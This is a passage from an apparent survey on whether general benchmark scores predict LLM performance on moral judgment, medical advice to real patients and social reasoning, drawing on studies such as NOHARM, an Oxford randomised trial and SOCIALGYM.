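The paired format also makes the score harder to interpret, because a model gets the mark only if both of its verdicts are right. A model that judges single scenarios correctly 80% of the time will score 64% if its errors are independent. A score of 64% on moral scenarios therefore doesn't mean the same as 64% on sociology.

A high score shows that a model can predict the conventional verdict on short, uncontroversial cases. That is worth knowing, because it would be alarming to take advice from a model that couldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly modest about ETHICS, which they describe as a test of basic moral knowledge. But when they introduced MMLU, they summed up the poor results of 2020 as near-random accuracy on "morality", a much broader claim than these questions can support.

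### Kearns's attempt to separate ability from size

Discriminant validity, or low correlation with tests of other abilities, is hard to show for language models because the general factor makes nearly all scores rise together. A test can therefore correlate strongly with tests of abilities it was not meant to measure.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that model size was responsible for much of this pattern. Across 4,395 open models, scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard had an average rank correlation of 0.64 between subtasks. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size matters, but most of the agreement between subtasks remained without it.

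Kearns then built a statistical model in which larger language models tend to have more of several hidden abilities, and these abilities determine the scores. Each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is a weighted combination of the abilities a subtask needs, plus an error term for whatever is peculiar to that subtask. β is the subtask's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with ability, and c is the score from guessing. On a subtask with two options, c is 0.5, and a model scores 0.75 when its ability equals the difficulty.

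An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variation. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and keeping track of many steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for language model size.

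The thesis's results make this doubtful. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have split the general factor. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity but made the other four slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities helped to predict new results. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask to fit how it depended on them, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, which Ruan and colleagues had used for their scaling laws. Kearns's model did better on 12 subtasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). One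 subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages.

The method could still help show whether a supposed test of something like empathy measures anything distinct. So far it has done this only for multiple-choice puzzles, which Kearns acknowledges are contrived and unlike real situations.

### Stating a theory before building the test

Kearns let the data suggest what the abilities were. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should start with a theory. A nomological network is a statement of what an ability consists of and how it relates to other abilities and to observable behaviour. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. On their account, an ability gets its meaning from these relations, much as a chess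 piece is a bishop because of how it moves rather than its shape.

Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example and takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning. Good reasoners tend to have good working memory, but Freiesleben treats emotional intelligence as unrelated to reasoning in this example.

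With the network in place, researchers build a test for each narrow task. They check that its items represent the task and that two independently made tests of the task give similar results. If the score is meant to stand in for a real skill, such as filling in tax forms, they must also check that it predicts that skill. They then combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, test many models, and compare the correlations with those the theory predicts.

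If models with high reasoning scores turn out to have poor working memory, either the tests are bad or the theory linking the two is wrong for language models, and researchers can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing. Changing the theory also has the drawback of changing what researchers mean by "reasoning".

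Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. This is hard to show for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach doesn't tell researchers what reasoning is.

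Messick and Kane's question may be more useful, though, to an organisation choosing a model. A hospital needs to know whether a score justifies letting a model advise patients, and it could find out without a complete theory of reasoning. Freiesleben accepts that Messick and Kane's approach will matter more once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

Kearns warns against applying whole theories of human ability to language models, because people don't have scaling laws and don't train on test questions. The thesis still uses psychology's methods of measurement, and Kearns suggests that later studies use theories of cognitive ability to specify the expected factors in advance. Ilić and Gignac's results give the warning some support, because they took their four expected abilities from the same Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and that structure did not fit the models'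 scores. Freiesleben replies to this kind of worry that people will understand "reasoning" or "morality" in the human sense whatever researchers intend, so the human theory is the right place to start, even if it needs revision later.

### Whether a badly defined test can still predict

Defenders of general scores can accept most of these criticisms and still reject the conclusion that a score applies only to the items it samples. A doctor can use a substance in the blood to predict a disease before anyone knows what the substance does. Similarly, a benchmark might predict which model gives better advice even if it has no clear definition and a haphazard set of questions.

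Kearns's results offer some support for this reply. The principal components had no definition, but they predicted performance on all 19 subtasks better than model size did, with an average error of 1.47 against 3.56. On the sarcasm subtask, the closest to social understanding, the errors were 0.53 and 3.26. Kearns's more carefully constructed abilities had the same error there as the principal components, 0.53. But every subtask came from the same collection and used multiple choice, so this is evidence of prediction between similar tasks.

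The two sides also interpret the same correlation in opposite ways. If scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence rose together across models, that would be a problem under Freiesleben's procedure, because the example theory predicts that they should be unrelated. For someone choosing a model for a helpline, the same result would be welcome, because an ordinary reasoning benchmark would help identify the better candidates. The general score would then be useful, as the critics' opponents claim, even though the critics would be right that the emotion test didn't measure a separate ability.

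Settling the disagreement over prediction requires studies that test the same models on a general benchmark and on the social task, with a separate standard of success for the task, such as whether patients choose the right kind of care. Better definitions or more correlations between exams cannot settle it. The models should come from several families and include some of similar age and strength. Researchers should fix their method of prediction before they see the new results, and check whether the benchmark predicts better than model size or release date alone.

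If general scores passed such a test, the critics' conclusion would be wrong for that task, even if nobody could say what the benchmark measured. If the scores did not predict performance among models of similar strength, they would be little help to most buyers. The critics' point about sampling also applies to this evidence. Scores that predict how well models label political posts may not predict how well they calm an angry customer, so defenders of general scores need results from several quite different social tasks.

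## The view that reliability must be tested with real cases and real users

Some researchers, many of them doctors, argue that even a benchmark that met all the critics' demands could miss the failures that matter most, because it would test a model alone on cases that somebody had already tidied up. Real cases are messier, and the outcome also depends on what people tell the model, how they read its answer and what they do afterwards.

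On this view, a clinic should test a model on its own patients' records, and then watch patients use it, before relying on it. The Oxford Internet Institute compares such testing with the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass. The argument also applies to tools that give other kinds of advice, such as legal research tools, but the best evidence comes from medicine.

### Cases that arrive already written up

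A medical exam question usually gives the patient's age, the symptoms that matter and the relevant test results. In a consultation, the doctor has to find these things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". The doctor asks questions to bring out the patient's main worry, test the patient's own explanation, and turn a story into a case that somebody can act on. A patient who complains of indigestion may not mention that the pain comes on when climbing stairs. An exam question supplies the results of this questioning, so a high score can't show that the model would have asked about the stairs.

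*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) states that current models have enough medical knowledge for clinical work and attributes their failures to how developers train them. Learning to predict text teaches a model little about facts missing from that text. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that people like and find helpful. Neither stage directly rewards the model for asking a question that would change the diagnosis.

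### Exam scores and real hospital notes

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether exam scores predict accuracy on real records. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set drawn from the US Medical Licensing Examination, and used ones whose correct answer was a drug or diagnosis. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions and on the matching cases, which came without answer options.

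| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Notes matching questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam scores and performance on the notes as modest, but in their figures it is r = −0.06. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the notes. A hospital choosing by exam score would have picked a model that was right about a third of the time on the notes.

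With only seven models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.7. The last column also shows that the exam had some predictive value. When a model had answered a question correctly, its average accuracy on the matching notes was 45%, compared with 36% on all the notes. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which may explain much of its fall. Some of the matches were probably poor, since two cases that share a correct answer may have little else in common.

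All seven models are now outdated, but the study's reasons for the gap may still apply. MedQA questions focus on diagnosis more often and treatment less often than real notes do, and their cases leave out most of the irrelevant detail found in real records.

### NOHARM and the harm in real consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm a model's advice could do. They released the first version of their benchmark in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in 2026.

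The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where family doctors can send a specialist a written question about a patient. Wu and colleagues selected 100 of these questions, ten from each of ten specialties. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. Three doctors independently weighed each action's benefit against its harm and rated the harm of leaving out an action the patient needed. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

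In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, bringing in her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. The study gives this recommendation as an example of a weaker answer.

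In the 2026 version, models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no action. These percentages come from comparing the advice with experts' ratings on selected cases. They don't measure how many patients would be harmed, because a doctor might catch the error or the patient might ignore the advice.

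Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version, compared with about 64% expected from random recommendations. In the 2026 version, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. A multiple-choice exam is badly suited to finding this kind of mistake because it lists the right action among the options.

The 2026 version scores the errors in both directions. Precision, P, is the share of a model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Both count a severe item as heavily as 24 mild ones. The main score combines them:

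F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.4 gets an F1 score of 0.57, so it can't score well by making only a few safe suggestions.

Wu and colleagues also wrote ten altered versions of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, and recorded each model's worst score across them. A model's worst score will be below its average if its answers vary at all, so comparing the drop between systems is more informative than the drop itself. Scores fell less for clinical systems that look up medical sources before answering than for general-purpose models. The clinical systems also needed no special instructions, whereas the general-purpose models performed best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, which few patients would think to request.

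### What general scores said about NOHARM results

The first version compared 31 models' results with their scores on five other tests. Its safety score, which fell with the number and severity of harmful errors, correlated at 0.61 with GPQA Diamond and 0.64 with LMArena. Taken separately, those tests explain 37% and 41% of the variation in safety scores. Wu and colleagues concluded that clinical safety is a distinct dimension of performance that existing benchmarks don't easily predict.

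Safety seems about as closely tied to general ability as most other things that benchmarks measure. The rank correlation between safety and GPQA Diamond scores was 0.66, almost the same as the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. A model's size, age and use of step-by-step reasoning did not predict safety, so the general tests were a better guide in this sample.

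The exam results give little support for choosing a medical model by its medical knowledge. MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with safety, but scores on GPQA Diamond, which has no clinical questions, did. MedQA was significantly related only to restraint, the habit of avoiding doubtful recommendations (r = 0.51). No test was significantly related to completeness, which measures how often a model recommended every important action. This is a serious gap because much of the severe harm came from omissions. But with at most 31 models, the study could easily have missed a real correlation.

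The 2026 version no longer reports these correlations. It also uses newer models and different scoring, so the earlier figures are evidence only about 2025 models.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Less evidence of this kind exists about mental-health support. The closest study is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which tests how well chatbots judge how urgently someone needs care. It uses 112 messages, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-4o got 42.0% right, GPT-5 45.5% and GPT-5.4 42.9%. These differences are within the margin of error of about six points, so the results show no improvement over three generations of models, although the later ones are far stronger on general tests.

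All three recognised every emergency. Their mistakes were in the less urgent cases, where they tended to recommend faster care than the person needed. This is safer than recommending care too late, but a helpline that sent everyone to hospital would be unworkable. The study doesn't compare these results with general benchmark scores, and answering a single message is a small part of counselling. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives another reason for caution, arguing that the way a test asks for a triage decision also affects how often models seem to fail.

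### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

None of these studies involved a patient talking to a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested that directly in a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to get medical help. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

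The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the first three groups had to consult their model at least once. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone named the conditions they had considered and chose a course of action. Each group produced 600 responses.

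When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did no worse than the people using a model at choosing an action, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using a model named one, nearly half of the controls did.

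Later papers usually cite the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%, but the choice of action matters more for a patient's safety. The gap on that measure was only about 12 points, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and its users could have been due to chance. The models alone also chose the wrong action more than four times in ten, so even perfect communication between users and models would have left many people with bad advice.

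The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. They were not in pain or frightened, and they could reread their symptoms. This limits what the trial can show about absolute accuracy, but it is less of a problem for the comparison with the control group, who were acting too. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that studies with written cases are not enough, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and follow them when they fall ill.

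### Where the conversations failed

Bean, Payne and colleagues searched the transcripts to find out when the right answer got lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Scores fell by about 26 points when the models had to rely on a conversation with a user instead of the full scenario, largely because they had less information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The user added more later in only seven of those 16.

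An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the conversation had produced a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of conditions correct, so people seem to have had little idea which suggestions to keep. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

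Some of the errors clearly came from the models. For example, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, examined twelve of the trial's longest conversations using a method for judging how future doctors talk to patients. The models were nearly always polite, but they structured conversations poorly and rarely asked targeted questions. In one exchange, a model told a user with stomach pain that the symptoms would probably pass. After the user mentioned vomiting twice in a week, it called this a cause for concern, but when asked whether to see someone that day, it replied that it could find no relevant information. Twelve unusually long conversations can't show how common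 these problems were, but they suggest why extra medical knowledge might not have helped.

People may also struggle to tell which model is giving them better advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three highly. The groups are tiny, but the result is a reason not to rely on popular votes such as LMArena's when choosing a model for medical advice.

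### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

A trial with over a thousand people is expensive, so the Oxford researchers checked whether two cheaper tests would have given the same warning.

The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60%. For each model and scenario, the researchers compared this score with how well the model's users had done, and found almost no relationship. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

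This result concerns the level of performance and where failures occur. It is weak evidence about ranking, because three models are too few to show whether the one with the best exam score is also the best one to use. The models' ranking was partly the same with and without users. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions on its own, and its users also named the fewest, even though a relevant condition came up most often in its conversations.

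The second substitute was a simulated patient, a language model that played the participant, consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than people did, and chose the right action in 57.3%. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

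The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher at choosing an action, real users scored only about three points higher. Simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A language model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms fully and accepts sensible advice, whereas many people leave symptoms out and don't accept the advice.

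Researchers still use simulated patients because this lets them test new models in days. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight models explain to simulated patients what to do after leaving hospital. GPT-5.5 did best, with full marks for clinical relevance, but it covered only about 70% of the topics it should have, and its patients scored 72% on questions about their care afterwards. Anxious and distrustful patients understood less than others with all eight models. Larger models were not always better, since patients understood more from the small Qwen3-4B than from the much larger Llama 3.3.

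*MedRoundsQA* (2026) used a simulated patient to compare models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases. The physicians correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases and the models 27%, and the physicians needed about 40% fewer exchanges. The comparison is fair in that both groups questioned the same simulated patient, but it doesn't show how either would have done with a real one.

### Later studies with real patients

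The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so anyone choosing a model now needs evidence about newer ones. In two later studies, newer models interviewed people about their own symptoms, but neither study repeated the trial's design.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One answered health questions in the ordinary way and let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before suggesting what might be wrong, two using a doctor's standard questions and two choosing their own.

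The researchers compared each chatbot's five suggestions with the clinician's diagnosis that 1,228 users later reported. The chatbots that interviewed users were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All five groups used the same model, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted any of this improvement.

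*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE, a Google system running on Gemini 2.5, before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE and which from doctors rated them about equally appropriate and safe, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

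A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of dangerous chats could be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded mental-health problems. Google employees helped run both studies.

Both studies show that a newer model can get the necessary information from real people if its designers make it ask. However, they measured the quality of the model's list, not what patients concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, more of the loss came when people drew their conclusions.

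### Whether the interface is to blame

Defenders of general scores can reply that the interface is as much to blame for these failures as the benchmark, and that a failure in use does not show that the benchmark was wrong. If a chat window lets people leave out many of their symptoms, designers should fix the window, and a more capable model will then help more. The results from SymptomAI support this reply, since changing only the instructions made the same model noticeably more useful.

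In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. People who know which symptoms matter can tell the model about them and are better able to judge its suggestions.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial with 101 practising physicians for the 2026 version of NOHARM. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. AI help improved their plans, but they left a lot of good advice unused. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did alone. The physicians sent GPT-5.4 only 1.8 messages per case on average, and those who sent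 more did no better.

Other results are less favourable. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the earlier evidence that language model assistance makes clinicians more accurate as limited and mixed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both of the effects named in its title. The physicians in that study answered each question alone before they saw the model's answer, and answering correctly at first did not guarantee that they would keep their answer.

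The reply is good guidance on where to look for improvements, but it is less helpful to a clinic that has to choose a product now, because its patients will use the model through whatever interface it has. If that interface keeps patients from getting most of the relevant information the model could provide, a higher benchmark score will make little difference to them. Better interfaces could make general scores more useful by removing some other causes of failure. Showing this would require a trial of several models of different ability with the same well-designed interface.

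User testing is slow. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer generations of models. A trial also tests only one combination of model, interface and users, and changing any of them may change the result.

One compromise is to screen models with cheap tests and try only the best ones on people, as Jang and colleagues intend to do with DischargeBench. This saves money, but it works only if the screening doesn't exclude models that patients would have used well. The only way to check is to include a few rejected models in the user trials.

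## Whether general scores predict social reasoning and interaction

A helpline choosing a chatbot for distressed callers could use a general test such as MMLU-Pro or one labelled as social. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compares both kinds of test with tasks that require working out what people believe, feel or mean. It comes closest so far to settling the dispute over whether general scores predict social reasoning, because all the tests were run on the same models and the researchers tried to predict results for model families they had held back.

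### Twenty-three models and eight tasks

The 23 open models came from six families: OPT, Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They came out between 2022 and 2024 and have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the models people use now.

Gevers and Daelemans used four established tests of common sense as predictors. In WinoGrande, a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag, it picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. Physical IQA covers the use of objects, and Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions. The study also included a repaired version of each test, with the questions reworded or the bad ones removed.

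Three more tests served as controls: GPQA Diamond, the BLiMP grammar test, and the algebra, logic and college mathematics questions from a corrected version of MMLU. They have no social content, so they show how much general ability predicts by itself.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone wrongly believes | 192 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
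| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies without saying it | 121 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | 100 |

False-belief tasks come from child psychology. In a typical one, a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone else moves them. To say where she will look for them, the model has to keep track of her belief, which is no longer true.

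Gevers and Daelemans calculated the probability each model assigned to the words of every answer option, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. On four tasks they also subtracted the probability the model assigned to the same label after an empty prompt, because a label such as "angry" may score highly just because the word is common. This method gives the same result every time, but the models never wrote a reply, so the test is very different from a conversation with a caller.

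### How often the benchmarks picked the right models

Gevers and Daelemans compared eight benchmarks with eight tasks, and corrected for the fact that about three of the 64 pairs would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Most of the positive rank correlations that remained significant were with the False Beliefs and TRIP tasks, and WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs reached 0.88. Sarcasm also correlated with the benchmarks on plain accuracy, but less consistently on macro-F1, which weights rare answer categories as heavily as common ones.

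No positive correlation remained for recognising feelings, presuppositions, indirect requests or times. On implicature, models with better commonsense scores tended to have lower macro-F1 scores.

A buyer cares most about which models rank highest. Gevers and Daelemans compared the three best models on each benchmark with the three best on each task, using the Jaccard score, which divides the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share one model contain five different models, so their score is 1/5, or 0.2. No benchmark averaged above 0.25 across the tasks, so a buyer who shortlisted a benchmark's top three models would typically have found about one of the three best for a task.

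Models also moved by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task. For comparison, two random lists of three from 23 models would have an average Jaccard score of about 0.08, and random shuffling would move each model by 7.7 places on average. The benchmarks were therefore better than chance, though not by much for the whole ranking.

The word "social" in a benchmark's name was a poor guide to how well it predicted accuracy. Social IQA had an average correlation of 0.28 with accuracy on the eight tasks, while Physical IQA, which is about objects, had 0.38. Social IQA predicted the social tasks somewhat better than the others, but across the whole study, benchmarks predicted tasks from their own subject area less well than those from other areas.

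### Partial correlation

A benchmark and a social task may correlate only because larger models do better on both. Partial correlation removes this shared influence. With x for the benchmark, y for the task and z for model size, it is

r(xy, without z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose benchmark and task scores correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with model size at 0.8. The partial correlation controlling for size is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so size accounts for almost all of the apparent link.

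Gevers and Daelemans had several influences to remove at once, which takes four steps.

1. Replace all the benchmark and task scores with ranks.
2. Predict each model's benchmark rank from its size, its family and its scores on the control tests. Keep the error, which is the part that these facts don't explain.
3. Do the same for its rank on the task.
4. Correlate the two sets of errors.

A positive partial correlation means that models that do better on the benchmark than expected from their size, family and general ability also do better on the task. No partial correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests.

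This evidence against the benchmarks is weaker than it looks. Some estimates were still large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP, but 23 models are very few for an analysis that has to account for six families and several other influences. The Mistral family has only two models. Removing the effect of family also removes any average difference between families, such as Gemma and Llama, and that difference may be what a buyer wants to know.

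### Leaving one family out

A second method deals with the buyer's problem more directly, by predicting how well models from an unfamiliar developer will do.

1. Set aside every model from one family, such as Gemma 2.
2. For each remaining model, average its commonsense scores, after putting the tests on the same scale. Average its control scores in the same way.
3. Use these five families to estimate how results on the social task depend on size, the control average and the commonsense average. Gevers and Daelemans used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small so that a few unusual models can't distort them.
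4. Predict the task score of each model that was set aside.
5. Repeat for the other families, until every model has a prediction made without its relatives.
6. Do it all again without the commonsense average, and see how much worse the predictions become.

The last step measures incremental validity, which is what a score adds to a prediction that already accounts for other known facts. Setting aside whole model families matters because models in the same family share much of their training. Including results from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for example, would make the 27-billion-parameter version easy to predict.

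The predictions are scored by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a model's actual score, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of all the scores. Perfect predictions give 1. Guessing the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

| Task | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | 0.24 | 0.08 |
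| Implicature, Indirect Requests | not positive | positive |
| TimeDial | positive | not used |
| CEI (feelings), SARC7 (sarcasm) | negative | negative |

Size and the control tests alone failed to predict accuracy on False Beliefs (R² of about −0.28), but adding the commonsense scores made the prediction moderately good. This supports the view that ability carries over to new tasks. It also counts against explaining everything by a general factor, because general ability and size did not predict this task across model families.

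Accuracy on sarcasm correlated with benchmark scores when all the models were compared together, but the relationship did not hold for model families left out of the estimate, which is why the second method is needed.

The failure to predict scores on feelings is harder to interpret. CEI has only 31 items, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Even a benchmark that measured the right ability could not predict such noisy scores very well. Gevers and Daelemans also warn that six families amount to six trials, and the positive R² values above are slightly inflated because they come from whichever set of commonsense tests worked best.

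A tentative explanation is that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks. In both, the model picks the option that fits a described situation. Implied meanings depend more on context and the speaker's intention. If this explanation is right, the good results are partly due to transfer between similar tests, and a helpline should expect less transfer.

### Whether repairing a benchmark helps

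Critics of benchmarks often ask for cleaner items and better definitions, but repairing the tests did not improve prediction. Three of the four repairs left the ranking of models largely unchanged, so they could predict little that the original tests did not.

WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, did change the ranking, and its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Models may have scored well on the original partly by relying on patterns in wording, which could also help them with false-belief questions. If so, the rewording made WinoGrande a better test of common sense but a worse predictor of False Beliefs scores. Critics may still be right that faulty items make a score hard to interpret, but a buyer can't assume that the repaired test is more useful for choosing models.

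### Twenty-two games between models

Taking part in a conversation is a different task from picking the answer to a question about one. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another, with the rules deciding who won. The games included Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games such as Coup, and hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which villagers try to find the werewolves among them by talking. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of the ten is among today's strongest.

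From 4,588 games, He and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of D points means an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

GPT-4o-mini was rated 66 points above the small Qwen3-4B, so it should beat that model about 59% of the time, even though its MMLU-Pro score was lower (64.8% against 67.2%).

| Rank correlation with | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
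| Overall rating | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Simple strategy games such as Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Bargaining and card trading | about 0 | about 0 |
| Keeping a secret (by the rules) | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Keeping a secret (by a model acting as judge) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The overall figures are good evidence that general scores predict social performance. Two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, ToMBench and FANToM, correlated with overall play at 0.89 and 0.83, only slightly higher than the exams did. However, hidden-role games made up 43% of the games behind the overall rating, which closely tracks results in those games. MMLU-Pro scores would not have helped a company choose a model to bargain with suppliers.

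The ten models also differ widely in ability, and these correlations would be weaker among models of similar ability (range restriction). Among the six models that score between 59% and 75% on MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation with the overall rating falls to about 0.35 in the published figures.

He and colleagues measured secret keeping in two hidden-role games. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and each has to give a clue that shows they know it without giving it away. They counted how often a model avoided saying the word in its clue. In Spyfall, they counted how often it avoided naming a secret location in discussion. Both measures correlated strongly with FANToM, at 0.85 and 0.91, and fairly strongly with PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognises that sharing some private information would be wrong.

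So a test close to the skill seems to have predicted it better than a general exam did. But with ten models, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the gap between the two tests could be much smaller than it appears.

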